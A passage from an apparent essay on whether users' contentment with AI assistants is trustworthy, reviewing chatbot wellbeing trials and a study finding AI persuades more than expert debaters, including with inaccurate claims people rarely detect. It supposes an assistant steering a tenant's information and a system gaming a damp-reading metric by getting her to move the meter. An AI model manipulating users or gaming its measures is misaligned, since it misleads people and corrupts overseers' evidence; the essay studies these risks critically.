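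People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics. But talking about personal matters may not have harmed them. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation. The politics group was slightly better off than these people, and the personal group was about the same. This comparison is less reliable, though, because people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or twenty.

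In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different conversation topics. On average, people became very slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

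People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their initial levels of both. But participants chose how long to talk, and those who became lonelier during the month may have turned to the chatbot more as a result.

Sharma and colleagues mention another randomised trial, by Luettgau and others. According to its title, people readily follow personal advice from AI, but it does not improve their well-being. Together these trials give little reason to think that ordinary chatbot use makes most adults much better or worse off within a month. They also show that people's intention to return to a chatbot is poor evidence that it is good for them.

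### How long persuasion lasts

If a system made people content by changing what they believed or wanted, it would matter how long the change lasted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's opinions on British policy. The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of humans did, including 56 elite debaters who had each spent about eight paid hours preparing. The difference between the AI systems and these debaters was 4.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

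The AI systems' advantage seemed to come mainly from the amount of information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when held to human speed and message length, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People could hardly tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to people's sense that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

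Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants 5 to 10 months later, 2,782 rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but the study does not show what would happen if an assistant repeated its message every day. People's expectations of their own lives may also be harder to change than their opinions on policy, because daily experience can contradict what an assistant tells them, as when the tenant sees the damp every morning.

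It is not clear whether tailoring messages to each person makes them more persuasive. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found only small effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most results.

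### When contentment needs no suspicion

Fang and colleagues cite research in which chatbots made users less lonely, even after short use, and helped to prevent suicide. People also often want a system to influence them. Carroll and colleagues mention teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, which would be of little use if they didn't change anyone. AI persuasion could also leave people better informed if its claims are accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

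Approval still has some value as a measure. Users in the Claude data gave fewer thumbs-up to conversations that had led them to do something they regretted. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm versions more engaging, but after a month this advantage was less than two-fifths of what it had been after one conversation. Measuring later would have given less weight to short-lived appeal, though it would not remove the problem.

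If an AI system improves people's lives and they become more content, their contentment needs no special explanation. Suppose a system finds people in Rajasthan with undiagnosed high blood pressure and helps them get treatment, and their blood pressure falls and their life satisfaction rises. The developer's interest in good ratings would be no reason to doubt these improvements. Dismissing every contented user of AI would be circular in the way Barnes described.

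Giving up a hopeless ambition, as Nussbaum did with opera, can also be good for someone. An assistant that helped a person do so might benefit her, particularly if she later agreed that it had. The tenant's case is different because her damp flat could be repaired.

The studies cannot show which kind of case will be more common. The trials of regular chatbot use lasted four weeks, and most people talked for only 5 to 10 minutes a day. The persuasion study followed people for longer, but only after brief experimental conversations. Participants in all of these studies had formed most of their wants before they used a chatbot.

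None of these studies covers people who grew up with AI systems supplying much of their information and many of their options. Like those who have been poor or disabled since birth, these people will have no earlier life under different conditions for researchers to compare with. Comparing them with people who grew up without such systems would help only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

### Which of the five tests still work

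If the tenant's assistant also chooses the news she reads and the flats she sees advertised, asking who gains from her contentment and controls her information raises doubt about the contentment of every user of such an assistant, whether it helps or harms them. The test can still distinguish between systems, because users' contentment deserves more trust if the developer earns money when damp flats get repaired than if it earns money when users give high ratings. Whoever gains from users' contentment and controls their information should not be the only one collecting the evidence.

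People's choices are much weaker evidence if the system supplies both the options and the information. If the assistant never shows the tenant a dry flat she could afford, researchers can learn little from her decision to stay. They also cannot rely on her to notice false information, since people in the persuasion experiments seldom did. Her daily use of the assistant is weak evidence that it helps her, because people may keep wanting a chatbot after they have begun to like it less.

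Researchers could restore this test by giving her listings and advice from an independent source and making it easy to stop using the assistant without losing her records or contacts. If she still preferred her flat after that, her preference would deserve more weight.

Measuring momentary mood can still reveal hidden misery, but a good mood is even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when an AI system can improve a person's mood directly. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, might be in a good mood all day.

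For now, many adults can compare life with and without these systems. A trial could ask a random half of an assistant's users to stop using it for several months, then compare their health, friendships and finances with those of the other half. Asking both halves which life they prefer might be less informative. People who had stopped might be glad to be free of the assistant, while people who had kept it might be glad to have it, just as each version of Bob prefers his own views. Comparing the two lives will also become harder as fewer people remember living without such systems.

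Observed indicators are the most reliable, because lowering the tenant's expectations does not change them. An inspector can measure the damp, and a doctor can check her lungs. However, someone other than the developer needs to choose the indicators and take the measurements. If the developer also trained the assistant on the damp readings, the easiest way to improve them might be to get the tenant to move the meter to a drier wall. Death rates are much harder to manipulate, but they may change only after years of harm.
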